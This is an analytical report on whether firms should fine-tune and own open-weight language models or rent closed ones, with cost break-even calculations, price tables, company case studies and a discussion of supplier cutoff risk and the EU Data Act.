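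Private data can make the lead last if retrieval can't supply that data just as well. C3's programming system is a good example, because retrieval alone did so badly on it. A collection of documents is a weaker reason to train, because any model with the right tools can search it, and the unadapted Qwen did so as accurately as Thomson. Data about judgement is often more valuable. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity clause, which is usually important in a commercial agreement but almost never the main issue in a confidentiality agreement. Textbooks may not explain this, and a model that flags every indemnity wastes a lawyer's time.

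To train a model, the firm also needs a way to tell good work from bad. Code is easy to test, but legal work needs checklists, and experts disagree about what belongs on them. In one study that Kardos-Nyheim cites, three legal experts graded the same answers, and their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on such grades can learn a compromise that no expert would defend. Chen and colleagues found that on open-ended professional tasks, the automatic graders they tried, called reward models, were hardly better than chance at picking the best of several answers.

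A narrow task makes all of this easier. The firm needs fewer kinds of examples and can write a more precise check, and forgetting matters less when the model never has to do anything else. Firms that have trained their own models mostly use them for narrow tasks. Lorica reports that Thomson handles about 5 to 10 percent of the AI work in Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, chiefly the review of large document collections, while rented and smaller models do the rest. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Decagon, a customer-service start-up, sends 80 percent of queries to its own models. Constantin also reports that Anthropic reminded investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it sells Opus, but Tenet's own results on LAB make the claim plausible.

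A firm that meets these conditions still has to check that any improvement comes from training. It should compare at least three systems on cases not used in training: the best rented model, the newest open-weight model and the adapted model, all with the same documents and tools. Harvey's and Thomson Reuters' results show how easily better tools can be mistaken for a better model. The firm also needs enough cases to detect a gain. If two models both succeed 80 percent of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 8 points with 50 separate cases per model, and 1.8 points with 1,000. Most of the gains from training in these projects were between 2 and 15 points, so a test with 50 cases would often miss them.

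## What it costs to rent a model and to own one

An adapted model can do a firm's work as well as a rented one and still lose money. The firm pays to build it before saving anything, and the size of the saving depends on how many tokens the firm uses. If the two models do equally good work, adapting pays when

tokens per month × saving per token > build cost ÷ useful life in months + monthly upkeep

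A model's useful life ends when the firm stops using it, usually because a newer one does the job better or more cheaply. Owning a model here means controlling its parameters, though most owners still pay a host for the processors.

### List prices in late 2026

Suppliers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). They heavily discount cached input, which is text kept from an earlier request, such as a long set of instructions. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and from OpenAI, which has since added a newer version of Sol. The open-weight prices are from Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts models. Its competitor Together AI charges the same for all three. The last column assumes four input tokens per output token and no caching.

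| Model | Type | Input, per million | Cached input | Output | Mixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $14.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $7.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.00 |
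| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open-weight | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.18 |

Open-weight models are not always cheaper. A firm that moved from GPT-6 Sol to Kimi K3.1 Pro would save nothing per token, so it could not recover the cost of training at any volume. Comparing hosts may not help much either. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosts for Kimi K3 on OpenRouter when Moonshot released the model, and most charged the same as Moonshot.

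### Break-even at low and high volume

Suppose a firm rents Claude Opus 5.5 and could save $5.20 per million tokens by replacing it with an adapted GLM 5.3. Two engineers work on the project for six months at $20,000 a month each, and experts spend 300 hours writing and checking examples at $120 an hour. The training makes three passes over 200 million tokens. It costs $24,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Together AI charges to fine-tune the previous version, GLM-5.2. Building the model therefore costs $300,000, of which compute is 8 percent. Upkeep takes three quarters of one engineer's time, or $15,000 a month.

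| Tokens per month | Opus bill per month | Saving per month | Net result over 24 months | Net result over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $7,200 | $5,200 | −$535,000 | −$359,000 |
| 10 billion | $72,000 | $52,000 | +$588,000 | −$78,000 |
| 50 billion | $360,000 | $260,000 | +$5.6 million | +$1.2 million |

On these assumptions, owning a model that lasts two years breaks even if the firm would otherwise spend about $38,000 a month on Opus. If the model lasts only six months, the figure rises to $90,000 a month. Few small firms spend that much. A publisher that used Opus to read 100,000 contracts a year, at 20,000 tokens each, would pay only about $1,200 a month.

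Six months is a realistic life for a base model at present. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro in about three months and priced the new model a third lower. According to Kimi's *Model Pricing*, the company plans to retire all its K2 models from its own service by the end of December 2026, eight months after it released K2.6. A firm that adapted K2.6 can keep running it elsewhere, since it has the weights, but its competitors will be using better models. One of Harvey's custom models has already fallen behind. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) reports that general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat it on Harvey's own legal benchmark.

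A model's short life costs the firm less if it can reuse its examples and tests in the next version. The firm with 10 billion tokens a month would lose $78,000 on the first version. If the second version cost $100,000 instead of $300,000 and also lasted six months, the firm would gain $122,000 on it and be $44,000 ahead after a year.

The calculation also treats the saving as a return on adaptation, when it may come simply from changing models. If GLM 5.3 does the job without further training, the firm can save the same $5.20 per million tokens and spend nothing on building. Training would then have to recover its cost by improving the work or letting the firm use a smaller model. The $5.20 is a return on training only if the model was not good enough to use without it.

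Caching greatly changes the costs for agents, which reread the same text at every step. If 90 percent of an agent's tokens are cached input, 8 percent are new input and 2 percent are output, Opus costs 90 cents per million tokens and GLM 5.3 costs 43 cents, ignoring any charge for storing the text. The saving is less than a tenth of what it was, partly because cached input costs more on GLM 5.3 than on Opus. A firm running agents should therefore work from its actual bill, because a huge number of tokens may cost little.

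### Harvey's margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers. Harvey's fell from about 50 percent at the start of 2026 to minus 50 percent by June, according to Constantin, who cites a Bloomberg report based on a person familiar with the matter. These figures imply that Harvey's direct costs rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of revenue.

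Customers began using Harvey's agents far more after an update in March. In July, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reported that token use had risen 14-fold, and by September the company put the increase for the year at twentyfold. Any software company that charges a fixed subscription but pays its model suppliers by the token faces the same problem, because the customers who use its product most cost it the most. Artificial Lawyer expects the pressure on costs to spread as clients push back on law firms' bills and law firms push back on their software suppliers.

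Harvey's margin turned positive again after it released Tenet in August and, according to Constantin, made other changes to how it uses AI. Tenet may account for only a small part of the improvement. In August, about a month before Bloomberg reported the recovery, Harvey called the model a research preview and said it still had to bring the work into production. Price cuts may also have helped. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

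Training Tenet also seems to have saved little in running costs. Fireworks reports that Tenet costs $5.92 per task on Harvey's legal benchmark, compared with $5.62 for unadapted Kimi K3. If Harvey's published completion rates are right, the cost per completed task fell from about $52 to $30, but only because Tenet completed more of the tasks. Harvey's narrower models saved more. Its model for filling tables from large document collections costs about a tenth as much per cell as the strongest alternatives. A small Qwen model trained to search a law firm's past work costs 90 percent less per query than leading general models. Harvey made both measurements itself.

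A company of Harvey's size could probably afford the training. Running about 150 B300 processors for two months takes 219,000 processor-hours. That would cost $3.3 million at Fireworks AI's list price of $15 an hour, or $1.3 million at Together AI's price for processors that the host can take back at short notice. At Harvey's November 2025 revenue of $150 million a year, the fall in margin would have added $12.5 million a month to its costs. A start-up with a hundredth of the revenue would pay about the same for training.

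Owning the model gives Harvey a fixed cost only for training, although The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* argues that ownership turns a variable cost into a fixed one. Harvey still needs processors for every task, so if token use rises another twentyfold, most of its running costs will rise too.

### Thomson Reuters' $450,000 and $40 million

Chen and colleagues put the cost of Thomson's final training run at less than $450,000 for three weeks of processor time. The company spent about $40 million over two years, of which the final run was roughly 1 percent. The rest paid for staff, experiments, outside experts and suppliers, and most of it went on research and software that the company can reuse.

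Even the $450,000 may be hard for others to match. The team never had more than 368 B200 processors, so three weeks of training took at most 185,000 processor-hours. At Together AI's on-demand price of $9.29 an hour, those hours would cost up to $1.7 million.

At a saving of $5.20 per million tokens, Thomson Reuters would have to process 7.7 trillion tokens to recover $40 million. But Thomson handles only 5 to 10 percent of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. If Thomson cost nothing to run and the work it took over had cost as much per token as the rest, CoCounsel's total inference bill would still have to be $200 million to $400 million a year for the company to recover its money in two years. Cheaper tokens alone are therefore unlikely to justify the investment so far.

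Thomson Reuters also gives control as a reason. It describes Thomson as a model it fully controls, without the heavy inference costs of frontier models. The company may also run more work through Thomson. LawNext reports that Thomson would first appear as the default model in CoCounsel's Tabular Analysis, which reviews large numbers of documents.

Once the company has spent the $40 million, the next version costs much less. Chen and colleagues developed the current models in three months with fewer than three dozen engineers and scientists. If 35 people cost $25,000 a month each, another three months and another final run would cost about $3 million, which the company could recover on 590 billion tokens. So building another model may be worthwhile for a company that already has the tools and tests, even if building a first one isn't worthwhile for a newcomer.

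### Decagon and Ramp

Decagon's own models, which carry more than 80 percent of its traffic, each do one narrow job, such as recognising when a caller has finished speaking or checking an answer for invented facts. Decagon says in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* that about 90 percent of its workloads run on open models. It chose them to get faster replies rather than to cut costs, because a long pause spoils a spoken conversation. Together AI, which hosts the models, reports that reply time fell from seconds to under 400 milliseconds for 95 percent of turns.

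Together AI also says each turn costs Decagon nearly six times less than with closed models such as GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini is an old model, and the price of OpenAI's cheapest model has since fallen sharply. The July cut took Luna's input price from about $1 to 20 cents per million tokens, and GPT-6 Luna now costs 10 cents. Much of Decagon's cost advantage might be gone, but the speed would still be worth having.

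Ramp, the corporate-card company, is considering training its first model. Constantin reports that Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, told Bloomberg the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make a lot more sense. Ramp has not yet trained anything, so this shows a change in attitude more than a result. Ramp raised $750 million in June, so it can afford a failed experiment that would ruin a smaller firm.

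### What announcements leave out

A company announcing a model usually gives the cost of the final training run, if it gives any cost. The firm also has to pay for evaluation, before training and every time a rival model appears. At Tenet's $5.92 a task, running 1,000 legal tasks costs nearly $6,000 per model before anyone grades the answers. Human comparisons cost more. For one comparison, Thomson Reuters' attorney-editors wrote and judged 3,035 requests. If each request took fifteen minutes at $100 an hour, the comparison cost about $76,000.

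A company that already employs experts can easily overlook the cost of their labour. Thomson Reuters has more than 3,000 legal and tax specialists, according to Lorica. Harvey worked with Mercor, a supplier of expert-made training data, and with others to write examples and repair synthetic ones. A smaller firm has to hire such people or take its own best staff away from customers.

Serving a model can cost more than training it. Fireworks AI charges by the token to serve some fine-tuned models, but for others a firm must rent processors by the hour. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight B300 processors. Keeping such a server running costs $67,000 a month at Together AI's on-demand price and $88,000 at Fireworks AI's, even if nobody uses it. A firm would need to use 12 to 16 billion tokens a month before renting the server became cheaper than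 paying K3's per-token price. Fireworks AI shuts down idle servers after an hour by default, which suits overnight jobs better than services whose customers expect immediate answers.

Spheron's *Fireworks AI Pricing 2026* (2026) uses July prices to put the break-even point between hiring processors and paying per token at 50 to 60 million tokens a day for a model with about 70 billion parameters. Spheron hires out processors, so it benefits if firms think the threshold is low. By the end of November it charged $3.38 an hour for an H100, or $81 a day. If the token price is still 90 cents per million, the break-even point has risen to 90 million tokens a day. Fireworks AI has also raised its processor prices, while the price of tokens has fallen. It charged $11 an hour for a B300 in the spring, according to CostBench, and now charges $15.

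Large cloud companies pay far less for the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* assumes they can run a B200 for $1.73 an hour. At that rate, serving a Kimi K2 model costs 4 cents per million tokens if each user gets 38 tokens a second. At 95 tokens a second, it costs 29 cents, because the processors can serve fewer users at once. A firm paying Fireworks AI's $13 an hour would pay about 30 cents at the slower speed and $2.18 at the faster one, if it kept its processors just as busy.

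A firm that runs its own model also needs staff to keep it secure, which includes controlling access, installing software updates and keeping records for auditors. A host does much of this for its customers. Keeping data in one country also costs extra. Anthropic adds 10 percent for processing in the United States, while Fireworks AI adds 50 percent on many of the models it offers with this option. With both surcharges, the saving from using GLM 5.3 instead of Opus 5.5 falls from $5.20 to $4.92 per million tokens, and Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes more expensive than GPT-6 Sol would be with a 10 percent surcharge.

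A firm that owns a model retrains it whenever a better base model appears. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that future versions of Thomson may use a different base, possibly Inkling Large. The company would then have to repeat its training and safety tests.

### When renting is still the better choice

Falling prices are the best reason to keep renting, because a renter benefits from them without doing much work. Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less per token than Opus 5. It also uses fewer tokens per task, and Anthropic estimates a typical workload costs 40 percent less. Fable 5.2 is 20 percent cheaper than Fable 5.1. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge even without winning much of the market. A firm can therefore benefit from open-weight models even if it rents a closed one.

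These price cuts also reduce what a firm saves by owning a model. If the cost of renting a model as good as Opus 5.5 falls 3.45-fold a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, while the adapted GLM 5.3 still costs $2.00 to host, renting would cost $2.09 after a year, almost the same as hosting. The firm with 10 billion tokens a month would have saved about $256,000 by then, less than it spent on building the model. At 50 billion tokens a month, the firm would be about $0.8 million ahead after the year, compared with the $5.6 million estimated over two years at constant prices.

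Renting also suits firms with small or uneven volume, because it costs almost nothing in quiet months. An accounting firm may do most of its work in two months of the year, and a new product may have no customers at all. Renting can also be cheaper for work that can wait. OpenAI charges 30 percent less for many background requests if it has up to two hours to finish them, and 40 percent less if it has up to eight.

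A firm may have no choice but to rent a model for its hardest tasks. Harvey, for example, still uses Claude Opus for these. If an adapted model fails at a job, its low price per token doesn't help, and training it to do better may cost more than renting Opus for the few cases that need it.

### Why many firms do both

A firm can adapt a model for a task that recurs thousands of times a day in much the same form, and rent one for everything else. Thomson Reuters works this way, and Cursor offers its own Composer alongside models from other developers. Larger companies such as AT&T also mix models. Open models handle about 40 percent of AT&T employees' AI queries, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), which cites The Information.

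The share of requests that an adapted model handles overstates what a firm saves. Suppose the model handles 80 percent of requests, and the other 20 percent are harder and take five times as many tokens each. The model then handles only 44 percent of the tokens. At the prices of Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, the firm's bill falls by 32 percent, compared with 58 percent if the model handled 80 percent of the tokens.

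Decagon reports that within a year, open models fell from 19 to 11 percent of what large companies spend on language models. Their share of the work is probably larger, because they usually cost less per token. A company could move much of its routine work to open models and still spend most of its language model budget on Anthropic or OpenAI.

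## The risks of depending on a model supplier

Renting a model can be risky even when it is cheaper than building one, because the supplier decides who may use the model and on what terms. The supplier can cut off a customer, raise its prices or start selling a product that competes with the customer's. Its contract may also forbid customers to train competing models on its model's answers. The risk depends on what the firm uses the model for. If a publisher loses the model it uses to review contracts, its staff can do the work for a few weeks, but a firm that sells a coding assistant cannot offer it without a model.

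### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding assistant. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying the company had less than five days' notice. He worried that conduct like this would harm many others too.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". His other reasons were that he wanted to concentrate on lasting partnerships and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

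Windsurf lost access to Claude because of OpenAI's plan to buy it, and the purchase fell through the next month. Any company might hesitate to supply its main competitor, but Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Two weeks after the purchase closed in August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra.

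OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, so it could not wait long to see how SpaceX behaved. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice of cancellation, the most the contract allowed.

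The research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and made access to models a way to compete. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and Cursor had other models to offer. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, because Cursor and SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 together in July.

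OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family and that the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that more developers and businesses will get Astra. The new protections fit OpenAI's stated reasons, but OpenAI might have acted the same way if it mainly wanted a better deal.

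Smaller firms could not count on this outcome, since few have a parent company that trains its own frontier models. Both disputes also began with a sale, or reports of one. Founders who hope to sell their start-up should check whether its supplier can cancel after a change of ownership, because a buyer may pay less for a product that could lose its model.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

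Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex, so both compete with coding start-ups that rent their models. Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued in July 2026 that closed models give suppliers immense leverage. According to Constantin, he cited Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf while Anthropic was building Claude Code. Mensch sells an alternative to closed models, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. It also exists in law, where Anthropic released a plug-in in early 2026 that reviews contracts. Harvey, which rents Claude Opus, also sells contract review.

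A supplier that enters its customers' market has a cost advantage. Suppose a coding assistant costs $200 a month and a typical user consumes $150 of tokens at list price. A start-up that rents the model has $50 left. If serving those tokens costs the supplier 30 percent of the list price, roughly what Dylan Patel's figures imply, the supplier has $155 left from the same subscription. It has to pay for research out of that, but it can afford to charge less than the start-up. The advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the supplier could have sold those tokens to someone else for $150.

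Suppliers also need their customers. Patience cites a report that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers that large have bargaining power that a firm spending a few thousand dollars a month lacks. But a supplier may not find it worthwhile to enter a small specialised market. Anthropic has much more reason to build a coding agent than software for harbour masters.

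### Prices and contract terms

A firm can estimate its exposure to a price rise easily:

fall in gross margin = share of revenue spent on the model × price rise

If a firm spends 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on a rented model, a 50 percent price rise cuts its margin by 15 percentage points. Prices for a given level of ability have mostly fallen, so the greater danger may be a change in what the supplier charges for. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now bill large companies for usage on top of their subscriptions. After such a change, a heavy user's bill can rise steeply even if the price per token stays the same.

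A supplier's terms may also prevent a firm from using a rented model's answers to train its own. After two years of renting, a firm's best record of how to do its work may be thousands of answers that the model wrote and the staff approved. Belcak and colleagues recommend training a small model on such answers, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. A model that sorts invoices probably doesn't compete with anything they sell, but a coding agent might. If the firm can't use the answers, it has to write new examples. At fifteen minutes each and $120 an hour, 10,000 examples would cost $300,000.

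### What the EU Data Act covers

Customers in the European Union have some protection when they leave a supplier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates switching between "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. Under Article 25, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running and help the customer. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

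Whether these rules cover a language model depends on how the supplier sells it. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model businesses rent by the token is hard to distinguish from a cloud service. A consumer chatbot is probably outside the rules, because its users pay for answers rather than for computing resources they can configure. A legal assistant that only returns research or drafts may be outside them for the same reason.

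The customer can export the input and output data generated by its use of the service, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property. Gauci finds no route in the Act to a model's weights or training data, or to its outputs as such. A firm that paid to fine-tune a closed model could therefore probably take its examples but not the model. Even a right to export answers might not override a contract that forbids training on them. According to Deloitte Legal, suppliers can also still charge proportionate penalties for ending a contract early.

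The Act would not have helped Windsurf even if the company had been European. Its switching rules limit the notice that a departing customer has to give, but they set no minimum notice for a supplier that ends the relationship. Customers can complain to a national authority, which can impose fines, but an investigation would probably take longer than a start-up could survive without its model.

The European Commission has proposed exempting smaller providers and custom-made services from some of the switching rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the exemption for custom-made services applies to contracts from before 12 September 2025 and does not cover basic cloud infrastructure. The proposal could still change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

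### What open weights change

No developer can withdraw weights that a firm has already downloaded, so Harvey could still run Tenet if Moonshot closed. But Moonshot decides whether to publish its next model, and under what licence. On a podcast with Lambert in July 2026, Florian Brand said that MiniMax had made its licences more and more restrictive. Moonshot had by then promised to publish Kimi K3's weights without committing to a particular licence, so firms planning to build on K3 did not yet know the terms.

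A firm that downloads an open model can't easily produce the next version itself. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Without that account, the firm can train the model further, but it can't repeat the original training with improvements.

Many American firms now depend on Chinese developers for these releases. Cursor built Composer 2 on one Moonshot model, and Harvey built Tenet on another. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. Some American firms use American models instead. Abridge, for example, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights.

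Either government could interrupt the supply. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, though the security agencies kept up the pressure with an advisory on distillation in September. The effect of any future ban would depend heavily on its terms. If it stopped only new downloads, a firm could keep using its current model. If it prohibited commercial use, American hosts would have to drop the model, and a copy on the firm's own disk would be of little help.

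Chinese President Xi Jinping committed to openness in a speech in July, according to Lambert. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Models that firms have already downloaded therefore seem safe, but a future release might need a licence. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so it could restrict firms that rent from the developer less than firms that want the weights.

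American developers have begun to offer alternatives. In October, Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Patience reports that Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. Amazon's Ergo is another option, though it is nearly three months further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is.

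American suppliers of open weights are not necessarily more reliable. Meta was a leading supplier, then pulled back, and has since returned. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either of its new models and has no cloud business to sell them through. Amazon can earn money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, which gives it a clearer reason to keep publishing weights, though it could also reserve its best models for paying customers.

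### Protections for a smaller firm

How long a firm goes without a working model depends on how quickly it can switch:

days without a model = days needed to switch − days of notice

The table uses the notice that Windsurf and Cursor received. The switching times are assumptions for a firm with one main product.

| Preparation | Days needed to switch | Days without a model, 5 days' notice | Days without a model, 76 days' notice |
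|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 | 14 |
| Own tests and data, ready to use with any model | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Second model already handling some requests | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The cheapest protection is a set of tests and data that the firm can use with any supplier's model, which it needs anyway to compare models. The firm should keep its instructions, real cases and approved answers in its own files instead of in a supplier's system. It should also record which answers its staff wrote and which came from a rented model, because the supplier's terms may forbid training on the model's answers. These steps make it faster to find a replacement if the supplier cuts off access, but they don't keep the product running in the meantime.

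A second closed supplier protects a firm against an outage or a price rise at the first. It is less useful in a dispute about competition, because if a rival of OpenAI buys a coding start-up, that rival may well compete with Anthropic too. Both suppliers could then have the same reason to stop serving the start-up.

An open-weight fallback doesn't have this weakness, because the firm downloads the weights and keeps a copy of the licence that came with them. Storing a model as large as Kimi K3 is cheap, but keeping a server ready to run it is expensive, so most firms would arrange for a host to run it when needed or keep a smaller model instead. According to Patience, Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers, though this setup could probably serve only a few people at once.

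A fallback model has to handle real work before an emergency. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, half of the respondents used both open and closed models, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents named infrastructure costs (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent) and maintenance (24 percent) as obstacles more often than poor performance (17 percent).

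Regular practice with a second supplier can be cheap. A firm that uses 10 billion tokens a month on Opus 5.5 could send 5 percent of them to GLM 5.3 instead. At the list prices used earlier, those tokens would cost $1,000 instead of $3,600. The firm would save money as long as correcting the weaker model's extra mistakes cost less than the $2,600 monthly difference.

### Whether an adapted model only looks independent

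Sceptics can reply that a firm with an adapted model has only swapped one supplier for several. It needs a developer to publish the next base model and a host to run the current one, and it often still rents a closed model for difficult work. Anthropic made this point to investors about Harvey.

The adapted model also falls behind newer ones. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, a copy left unchanged for a year will handle tasks less than a quarter as long as an up-to-date successor can. This may not matter to a firm that uses the model to sort complaints, but a firm that sells a coding agent would soon lose customers.

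Still, these dependencies are easier to survive than a cutoff. If a host raises its prices, the firm can take the same weights to another. If the base model's developer stops publishing, the firm has months to find another base model while its product keeps working. If Harvey lost Opus, it could no longer handle its hardest tasks, but it could still do the work that Tenet does well.

A software company that adapts a model may still depend heavily on a closed supplier if its clients pay mainly for the hardest tasks. The adapted model might handle 80 percent of a law firm's requests, but if the firm subscribes for the other 20 percent, the company depends on the supplier almost as much as before. The company can measure this dependence by turning off the closed model in a test system for a day and checking how much of its paid work still meets its clients' standards.
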